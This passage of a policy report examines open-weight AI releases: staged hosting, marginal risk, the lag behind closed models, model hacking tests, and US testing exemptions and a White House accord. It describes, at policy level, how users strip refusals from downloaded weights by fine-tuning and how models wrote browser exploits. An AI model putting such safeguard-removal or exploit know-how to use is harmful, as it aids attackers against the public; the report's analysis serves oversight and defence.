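More recent reviews are similarly cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still cites 2025 research for the tenfold advantage of filtering and the limit of several hundred steps for unlearning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls built-in safeguards promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". An auditor should therefore be sceptical of a developer's claim that its safeguards are permanent, and ask who tried to remove them and for how long.

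Filtering would also change when an audit has to begin. If auditors find that a finished model contains too much knowledge about pathogens, the developer can't filter the data without repeating the most expensive part of the training. Before training started, the developer would have to decide that it might publish the weights and let someone check the filter. This would be awkward for a company like Meta, which built Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.3 on the same base model. Filtering the base model's training data would have removed the same knowledge from the closed version, where Meta could have controlled access to it.

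### Does it help to release a model in stages?

In a staged release, people first use the model through a service that the developer monitors, and the developer publishes the weights later. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group, then opening access to the public, and then allowing downloads if the evidence supports it. Before downloads begin, users might also fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to favor this stage, but that doesn't make the idea a bad one.

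A hosted stage gives the developer a chance to find flaws that the auditors missed while it can still fix them. Suppose that, in the hypothetical example, the developer hosts the open model for 60 days before publishing the weights. In that time it finds 80% of the missed flaws, each after 30 days, and fixes them completely. The auditors could then miss about 0.8% of all flaws, instead of 0.2%, for the same expected exposure.

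The hosted stage also gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their systems. The developer of an open model could do the same, and the organisations would know roughly how long they had before attackers got the weights.

A hosted stage is a poor test of deliberate misuse. Someone who plans to use the model for a serious crime has little reason to use a monitored service if they can wait a few weeks for the download. If the developer sees no one trying to make a weapon, this may only mean that such people are waiting for the download. The hosted stage is better at revealing accidental harm, unexpected uses and jailbreaks that people share openly. It can't replace the worst-case test, which should come first.

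The developer also has to publish the same model that people have been using. The closed release of Muse Spark 1.2 was in practice a first stage for Muse Spark Open, but Meta changed the model's safety training in between. Experience with the closed version is therefore good evidence of the open model's abilities, but weaker evidence of whether the new safeguards work or have side effects.

Some researchers have looked for an intermediate stage in which people run most of a model themselves but still depend on the developer. The developer could keep a small part of the model on its own server and end access by switching that part off. But according to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and the constant communication between the two parts slows the model. Another option is to encrypt the model so that it works only with inputs the developer has prepared.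 Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

A staged release is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of its hosted launch. That is enough time to discover an obvious problem, but a developer that has already announced the date will find it embarrassing to cancel. Thinking Machines says its staged releases don't have to end with downloadable weights. It hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it pause, and plans to publish more detailed criteria later.

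## How much risk does one more open model add?

A worst-case test estimates how dangerous a model could become if malicious users had it, but those users may already have something just as good. OpenAI took such alternatives into account for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines relied on the same reasoning when it compared Inkling with existing open models. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If the marginal risk is close to zero, keeping the model closed does little to protect anyone and deprives honest users of it.

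Meta could make this argument for Muse Spark Open. When it published the weights in October 2026, anyone could already download Kimi K3, which Lambert ranks higher.

### The comparison the argument requires

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors, one of them from Meta, set out the method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from computer security. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. The analyst then describes how serious the threat is without open models and what defences exist, before estimating how much risk open models add. Finally, the analyst considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and states the assumptions.

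Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, with very different results. In the first, criminals use an open model to find flaws in software. Criminals had used automated tools for this for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded with an open model, so they judged the marginal risk to be low.

In the second case, people use open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, but it took some skill. Once somebody has fine-tuned an open model for the purpose, a person with no skill can use it, often on a phone or laptop. Many people had already been harmed this way, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

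They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their method and found that six had left steps out. They wrote that the omissions didn't make the studies wrong, but that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk. The omissions don't show that open models are safe, either.

The US government took up the idea in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA asked whether a risk called for measures aimed at open models specifically or at AI more broadly. It recommended that the government not restrict open models for the time being, but monitor them and track the lag between closed and open ones. NTIA wrote that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal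 risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

### How far behind are open models?

The lag between the best closed and open models shows roughly how long an ability stays with companies that can monitor its use before anyone can download it. The research organisation Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 Epoch reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. The average gap since January was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

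*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures, from 3 December. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on an Artificial Analysis index to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Any estimate of the lag therefore depends on whether the researcher counts up to the open model's release or up to the present day.

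*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures only hacking ability. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Someone like a data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required ten years of security experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar results. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

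The gap was wider on the simulated company network where AISI later tested Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded from the two kinds of test that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Two other estimates are more recent. In a finding from October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the same lag in hacking that Barry reports, six to seven months, and names GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap widened after July. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, puts the lag at about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It uses METR's measurements, which express the length of task a model can complete as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla calculates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74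 times as long as the best open models can.

| What the researchers measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 | AISI | Almost 7 months |
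| Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Working out furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

The real gap may be larger than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for one they have never seen. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, also suggests that open models can look strong but cope less well with unfamiliar problems, though Clark isn't a neutral judge because Anthropic sells closed models. Private tests may also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through other hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

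### The Chinese models that set the baseline

Chinese companies have dominated open-weight AI for the past couple of years. DeepSeek's R1 attracted enormous attention in 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks, including coding, that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

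Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the strongest open model on the index Raschka uses. Moonshot offered it through an API on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's own results, including 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Raschka's figures are less favorable to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

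Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data to make the model less useful to criminals. The published version still solves 81% of the problems in a difficult security benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without this restriction. It therefore fails twice as often, but an attacker might recover some of the difference through fine-tuning.

### How much do they owe to distillation?

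Some American officials believe that Chinese developers caught up partly by copying. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of improperly distilling American models and illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The same report says that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Even if Moonshot did train on American models' answers, it also had a lot of computing power for its own training.

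Kimi K3's test results are weak evidence that it was distilled from closed models. Raschka found it only 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out. But on the simulated company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, 11.5 steps further than Kimi K3, according to NIST. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a company collecting their answers would get few good examples. But a company that did all its own training with little data on hacking would have the same weakness.

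The answer affects how much control closed developers have over the baseline. If open models improve mainly by copying closed ones, each closed release helps improve open models a few months later, and closed developers could slow this by blocking customers who collect answers in bulk. Blocking them would achieve much less if Moonshot does most of the work itself.

Other developers can also use an open model's outputs to train their own models. They can collect as many answers as they like, along with the probability of every possible next token, and nobody can cut off their access. Muse Spark Open would probably be of little use to Moonshot, which has a stronger model, but it could help developers who are further behind. Meta's licence restricts this kind of training, but the restriction would be hard to enforce.

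### What does Muse Spark Open add?

Muse Spark Open's general ability seems to add very little risk, because someone looking for the most capable model to misuse would have better options. Meta claimed only that it beat the leading Chinese models in some cases. It was the best American open model for less than seven weeks, until Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka now ranks Ergo first among American open models, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

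Marginal risk depends on the threat, however. A small criminal group trying to hack into a company can already use Kimi K3, which completed the attack on the simulated network once, or GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch reported an experiment with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to write attacks that would need only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

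This is far more than Kapoor and colleagues had seen in early 2024, so their finding of low marginal risk is weak evidence about the risk from the models that first made such attacks possible. But a later model that is no better at hacking adds little further risk.

Muse Spark Open would increase the danger if it were better at hacking than these models, cheaper, or easier to run. It probably isn't better, since the first Muse Spark failed all ten of the complex scenarios Meta gave it, though Meta released the weights of a later version. Price is unlikely to make much difference either. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so attackers could already afford many attempts.

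Muse Spark Open needs far less hardware than Kimi K3, which is an advantage for a criminal who wants to avoid hosting companies and their records. Overall, the added hacking risk is probably small.

The added risk from chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge. In Meta's tests in April, the closed Muse Spark beat the best of three open models on chemical tasks but not on biological ones. Both Muse Spark and open models have improved since then, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A fair test would also require fine-tuning the rival models for the dangerous tasks, which OpenAI didn't do when it tested gpt-oss.

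A general benchmark can't replace this test. Muse Spark Open could be worse than Kimi K3 at coding but better at chemical synthesis problems. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed how widely a model's abilities can differ between subjects. Two models with the same overall score can therefore pose very different risks, depending on what their developers included in the training data or left out.

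### Small steps add up

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even when each one adds little. The table shows five open models from Epoch's index, each with a higher score than the one before.

| Open model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
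| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

No step was larger than 3.6 points, and each model's range overlaps with the next one's. Every developer after the first could have said that its model was not clearly more capable than one people already had. But the total increase was 9.4 points in 11 months, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the first and last ranges don't overlap. The index measures general ability, not danger, but small steps could add up in the same way on a test of hacking or virology.

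The problem is moving the baseline after every release. A company deciding whether to publish a model has good reason to compare it with what is already available that day, which shows what withholding the model would achieve. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know how much the risk has grown since a fixed date. It could also set a limit on the total, such as how much help any open model may give a novice with a pathogen, and apply it however little the latest model added. This is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' method, which allows for different baselines.

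### What about the company that goes first?

The argument that comparable open models already exist doesn't help the developer of the most capable one. Moonshot had no equally capable open model to point to when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it could point to closed models. Kapoor and colleagues consider that comparison legitimate because safeguards on closed models also fail, but the analyst then has to estimate how much misuse those safeguards prevent. Meta would face the same question if it published the weights of Muse Wonder.

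A leading developer may argue that someone else would soon have released a similar model, but even then its release brings the danger forward by weeks or months. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. In the Firefox example, a short delay could make an attack useless because users would have installed the update by then. A few months' delay helps less against a threat that defenders can't quickly counter.

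People also disagree about whether open models help defenders as much as attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. They could both be right about different victims, because Hugging Face had engineers who could set up GLM-5.2 within hours of needing it, while most hospitals have no such staff.

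Once one company has published a dangerous model, the others can say that theirs adds no risk. The least cautious developer then sets the standard for everyone. The others have little reason to test carefully, because they can expect to be excused whatever they find.

### Would restraint by one company help?

Supporters of open release answer these objections by arguing that criminals need only one capable model, so withholding the third or fourth best denies them almost nothing. If Meta had kept Muse Spark Open to itself, people who wanted a downloadable model could have used Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. In November they could have chosen Kimi K3.1 Pro or the French company Mistral's Large 4, whose weights came out in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

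Honest users would lose more, and some would move to Chinese models, despite the security weaknesses and censorship that American government tests have found in some of them. If Muse Spark Open's extra safety training works for people who leave it in place, publishing the model could reduce the total risk by drawing them away from models with weaker safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues say the marginal-risk method can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing a model or the downsides of withholding it.

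This answer is convincing for abilities that other open models already have. It is weaker for any ability in which Meta's model is ahead, and nobody can tell whether such an ability exists without the missing comparison in chemistry and biology. It also assumes that foreign developers' behaviour is fixed, although Moonshot chose to limit its model's hacking ability.

Moonshot's choice also suggests that a company can withhold a dangerous ability and still release the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did very well in Moonshot's coding tests after the company removed the cybersecurity data. Meta could try the same with knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, which far fewer customers need. Hardly anyone would switch to a Chinese model to get that knowledge, so the fear of losing users is a poor reason to leave it in.

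## What has the US federal government asked of open-weight developers?

The US federal government has asked very little of companies that publish their models' weights. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release, and in August the White House told developers that open-weight models were exempt. In September, Meta and five other companies signed an accord promising to work with external auditors. The accord makes no exception for open models, but it doesn't give the auditors power to delay their release.

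### Testing by agreement

Federal officials were testing unreleased models before Trump's order. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

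Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are particularly useful for judging an open release, because a determined user can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. CAISI can also run tests in classified settings, which helps when the test questions are dangerous.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier lab now took part in the government's testing. This was true only if Meta, which had launched Muse Spark four weeks earlier, didn't count as a major frontier lab. The article also noted that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed.

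### What the June order provides

The day before CAISI's announcement, news reports said the administration was considering mandatory reviews before release. Anthropic's warning in April that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in software had given the government's work on AI safety new urgency. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

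The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select. Those partners can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

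The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often shorten this to a 30-day review before release. The order doesn't name the agency that will examine a model during that time. It left the details to a framework that the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to design. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) calculates the deadline for that framework as 1 August.

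The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, and it tells officials to help places such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to security tools. These provisions make it clearer that the order is meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can use an equally capable model. That time would be at least as useful before an open release, since attackers can run a downloaded model without anyone monitoring them.

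The order does not exempt open-weight models. It defines a covered model by its hacking ability, whatever the developer plans to do with the weights. The only passage that even indirectly addresses open weights rules out mandatory licensing for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, which protects open and closed developers equally.

Even so, the programme might have missed Muse Spark Open. Meta's serious concern about the original Muse Spark was chemical and biological weapons, which the order's tests don't cover. CAISI does test for those, so an ordinary agreement between Meta and CAISI would have been more useful for this release than anything in the order.

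Lawyers who studied the order were uneasy about its secrecy. Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that developers receive the results only "as appropriate", that officials have no deadline for answering them, and that a developer has little chance to challenge a decision without seeing the basis for it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) added that the government could expand or narrow its reviews without telling the public, a concern that became relevant to open models within two months.

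### Did Meta sign a testing agreement?

Three weeks after Trump signed the order, the administration was pressing Meta to take part. *US Government Reportedly Urging Meta To Share Its AI Models* (Moon, 2026) linked the request to growing concern about security. OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models, and Meta said it hoped to sign the agreement soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

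As of early December, neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced a signed agreement. Meta could have signed one privately, but it named no outside testers when it announced Muse Spark Open in October. If CAISI did examine the model, Meta could easily have reassured people by saying so.

The Next Web (2026) described the dispute at the time as one of "pressure rather than penalty". It suggested that Meta might hesitate because a company that spends so much on AI wants to keep its newest designs secret, and a review gives officials an early look at them. It was also unclear what officials would test, how long they would keep a model and what they could do with their findings.

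Secrecy is a reasonable concern for Muse Wonder, but a much weaker one for a model whose weights Meta intends to publish, because the government would see the design only a few weeks before anyone could download it along with the weights. Developers who plan an open release therefore have the least to lose from an early inspection, yet officials chose to leave those releases out.

### Which open models are exempt?

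Officials described the finished framework to companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. Three news organisations reported what the officials said about open weights. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said the government would not put open-weight models through the tests. Bloomberg's report, published by The Straits Times, focused on Chinese models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, focused on American ones.

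| Report | Whose open models it describes as exempt | Who told the reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in CNA | Open-weight models in general, with Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples | Two people familiar with the discussions |
| Bloomberg, in The Straits Times | Those from Chinese developers | People familiar with the matter |
| The Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar | Those from American companies | People familiar with the matter |

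These reports are compatible. Ramkumar writes that under the framework, the government asks for models only if they are American, closed and state-of-the-art at hacking. That would exclude open models from every country and closed Chinese ones. But all three accounts depend on anonymous sources. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, another copy of the Bloomberg report, says the White House had no immediate comment.

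Exempting Chinese models probably changed very little, because the programme is voluntary and Moonshot was unlikely to submit its next model to the NSA. American developers have more reason to take part, because they have to deal with the administration. Industry executives told Ramkumar's newspaper that skipping the tests would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light later. Companies such as Meta and Nvidia might well have agreed to submit their open models if officials had asked.

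The exemption doesn't prevent the government from testing an open model. CAISI and its British counterpart had examined Kimi K3 less than two weeks before the meeting, even though its developer, Moonshot, is not an American company. As far as anyone has reported, officials have only given up asking for open models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American news reports, an exempt model might still face review later if its abilities increased sharply, though people may already have downloaded it by then.

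According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The threshold for hacking ability is classified. Ramkumar's sources thought that companies and officials might disagree about which models are state-of-the-art. It is unclear how the framework treats a model that starts out closed, as Muse Spark 1.2 did. If a plan to release the weights exempts the hosted version, a company could avoid the tests by promising to open the weights later. Otherwise, officials could test the model before its weights are released, when the result would still be useful.

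The exemption applies to individual models, so Meta isn't wholly exempt from the programme. In August, Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit anything because its models weren't among the most powerful. Muse Wonder, which came out in October, is closed and roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on the usual benchmarks, according to Lambert. If it is equally strong at hacking, it seems to be the kind of model the framework is meant for.

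Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer six days after the meeting. The exemption let Meta release the model without deciding whether to show it to the government first, but it can't have caused Meta to build Glimmer, which must have taken longer than six days.

The White House doesn't appear to have announced any change to the exemption since August.

### Why exempt them, and who objected?

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the administration's reasons at a security conference in Las Vegas. He said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He also argued against regulation in general, saying any set of rules would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the official process.

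Technology companies also put pressure on the administration, objecting to restrictions on open-weight models that some officials had considered. More than 70 of them had already signed the July letter defending open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open weights were good for AI's long-term development and security. Nvidia also leads the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

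Cairncross's second argument counts against binding rules, but the tests were already voluntary. Supporting open models doesn't require exempting them from the tests. A developer could decline, or take part and still publish its weights on the planned day. At most, an invitation from the White House might have put pressure on a small company that couldn't spare the staff.

A better defence of the exemption is that officials would learn little from testing open models. The tests look for new hacking abilities so that defenders can prepare. The best open models are about four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so officials should already have seen similar abilities in a closed model. Since there are few expert testers, exempting open models is a sensible way to use their time.

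However, this defence works only while open models lag behind closed ones, and only for abilities that closed models had first. It doesn't help with biology, for which the order has no test. It also relies on closed developers continuing to submit their models voluntarily. A rule that exempted open models only when they were clearly behind would keep most of the savings and still cover the rare open model that wasn't. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exempt models as cheaper, but a low price doesn't guarantee that a model is behind.

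Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a blog post on 27 July that his company was focused on "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The exemption a week later was a setback for him because the tests remained voluntary and covered only closed models.

Amodei's principle is attractive because it depends on what a model can do. If a hacking ability is dangerous enough for officials to examine in a hosted model, it seems to matter at least as much in one that anybody can copy. But the same test could affect developers very differently. A closed developer that fails can add filters, limit access and release its model a little later, while an open developer may have to withhold its weights. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from that difference. This is a good reason to check who sets the pass mark, but it doesn't make the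 argument wrong.

A mandatory rule would also be hard to enforce against Moonshot. American law could apply to American companies that host a Chinese model, but not to someone who downloads it from abroad. Amodei's policy would therefore mainly affect Meta, Nvidia and other American open-weight developers, unless the government also restricted foreign models.

Five Democratic senators were also dissatisfied. On the day of the meeting they wrote to Trump asking him to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They warned against a system in which American models face "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese ones seem cheaper and more predictable. The letter wasn't a response to the exemption, and the passage Reuters quoted contains no demand about open weights. The senators' proposal might widen the gap they were worried about,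 because it would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. But with a published law, American companies would at least know what to expect.

The senators had grounds for calling the system opaque. OpenAI had delayed its newest tools while officials completed the framework, and the White House had blocked the wide release of some new systems, according to Reporter.gr's *Το μανιφέστο του Μαρκ Ζάκερμπεργκ υπόσχεται να «σώσει» την Αμερική*, a Greek article that draws on The Washington Post. Officials didn't need a formal power to license models because the developers still controlled access and could respond to a phone call. A call to Meta about Muse Spark Open would have been useful until it published the weights on 15 October, and nearly useless after that.

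Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a new body in response to industry complaints about these improvised reviews. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, and it would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. The body could write separate rules for open releases, but Meta and smaller open developers might reasonably worry about those rules if the largest closed developers had most of the votes. When Bloomberg reported the proposal in August, it was unclear whether it would be part of the June order's programme.

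### Would sharing checkpoints be enough?

In his August essay, Zuckerberg called 30 days a fairly significant amount of time given how fast AI is moving, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεργκ*. He wanted the leading labs to work closely with the government throughout development instead of following a fixed timetable for every model. His plan to share checkpoints during training would replace that timetable. Meta would also lend technical staff to help secure government systems, according to *Zuckerberg’s Superintelligence Memo*.

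His complaint about delay is weaker for open releases than for closed ones. Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.2 for about two months before it published the open version. Officials could have examined the open version for 30 days without delaying its release, as long as Meta finished the extra safety training a month in advance. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after the model's hosted launch, so a 30-day examination starting at that launch would have delayed their release by at least 18 days.

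Checkpoints would have advantages for examiners. Most of a model's knowledge of a subject such as virology comes from the first stage of training, so a checkpoint from the end of that stage should reveal it. The model hasn't yet been trained to refuse, so examiners wouldn't have to remove its refusals. They could fine-tune the checkpoint for dangerous work, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and get an early estimate of the worst case. A study of one base model would also be relevant to every model built on it, such as Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.3.

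An early warning also gives the developer more choices. The developer could decide to keep the finished model closed before announcing an open release or promising the weights to anyone. Early in training, it could remove dangerous material from the remaining data, although the model would keep what it had already learned. Officials would have months to strengthen defences, compared with 30 days under the order.

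But checkpoints are a poor guide to hacking ability, which the government's tests are supposed to measure. OpenAI found with gpt-oss that a model can fail a simulated attack because it handles long tasks and tools badly. Models get much of that skill from post-training, so an examiner who relied on a checkpoint's failure in a network attack could seriously underestimate the model finished a few weeks later.

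A checkpoint from the first stage also reveals nothing about refusals. To find out whether the refusals survive fine-tuning, examiners need the final weights.

The only useful deadline for officials is the moment an open model is released, so any earlier checks would have to lead up to an examination of the exact file that people will download.

Open-weight developers could make that last examination unusually easy to verify. The examiners could publish a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if someone alters any part of the file. Anyone could then check that the model they downloaded was the one the examiners tested. Customers of a hosted model have no comparable way to know what is running on the developer's machines.

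The bigger problem is that Zuckerberg's proposal doesn't say what happens after officials find something. He gave few details of how the sharing would work (news.baeke.info, 2026), and he didn't specify who chooses the checkpoints, how often a lab shares one or whether an objection would delay release. A lab could share checkpoints, hear officials' warnings and publish the weights anyway. The June order has the same weakness because it also leaves the decision with the developer, but it does give officials a defined period with a model that is nearly ready.

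Zuckerberg warned that slower releases would endanger American leadership. Adam Billen, co-director of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said this was exactly what he would expect from Zuckerberg, who he said had been making the same argument for 20 years. Billen may be right about Zuckerberg's record, but his remark isn't an argument against sharing checkpoints, which would be a useful addition to a final test.

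### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zuckerberg signed for Meta and Huang for Nvidia, alongside representatives of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

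The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor will also check it, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

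None of these commitments distinguishes between open and closed models. They apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and publishing a model's weights would naturally count as deploying it. Meta would struggle to argue that the August exemption also covers the accord, because the exemption concerns government testing and the accord concerns a company's own controls.

The wording still fits a hosted model better. Meta promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour "during training and deployment". It can monitor any model it trains during training. After release, it can monitor Muse Wonder but not downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open. An auditor could accurately report that all of Meta's monitoring was working while thousands of people used an altered copy that Meta couldn't see.

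The auditor also has a narrow job, which is to review the company's procedures and assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If Meta's rules required it to test a model by fine-tuning it for harm before publishing the weights, an auditor could discover that Meta had skipped the test, which would be valuable. But an auditor who followed the accord literally would have nothing to report if Meta's rules didn't require the test. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves.

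The accord also doesn't let the auditor delay a release. The directors' committee comes closest to having that power, since it must ensure that the company fixes problems, and a firm committee could treat this duty as permission to hold back a model. Meta had already promised its independent directors a role in approving release criteria. The accord gives them a source of information outside the company, which they will need if they want to disagree with management.

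The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) gives a fuller version of the White House statement on technical controls.

| What the companies agreed to do | By when | What it could mean for an open release |
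|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | They can check the company's tests before it publishes the weights |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | 31 December 2026 | The controls can cover training and hosted use, but not downloaded copies |
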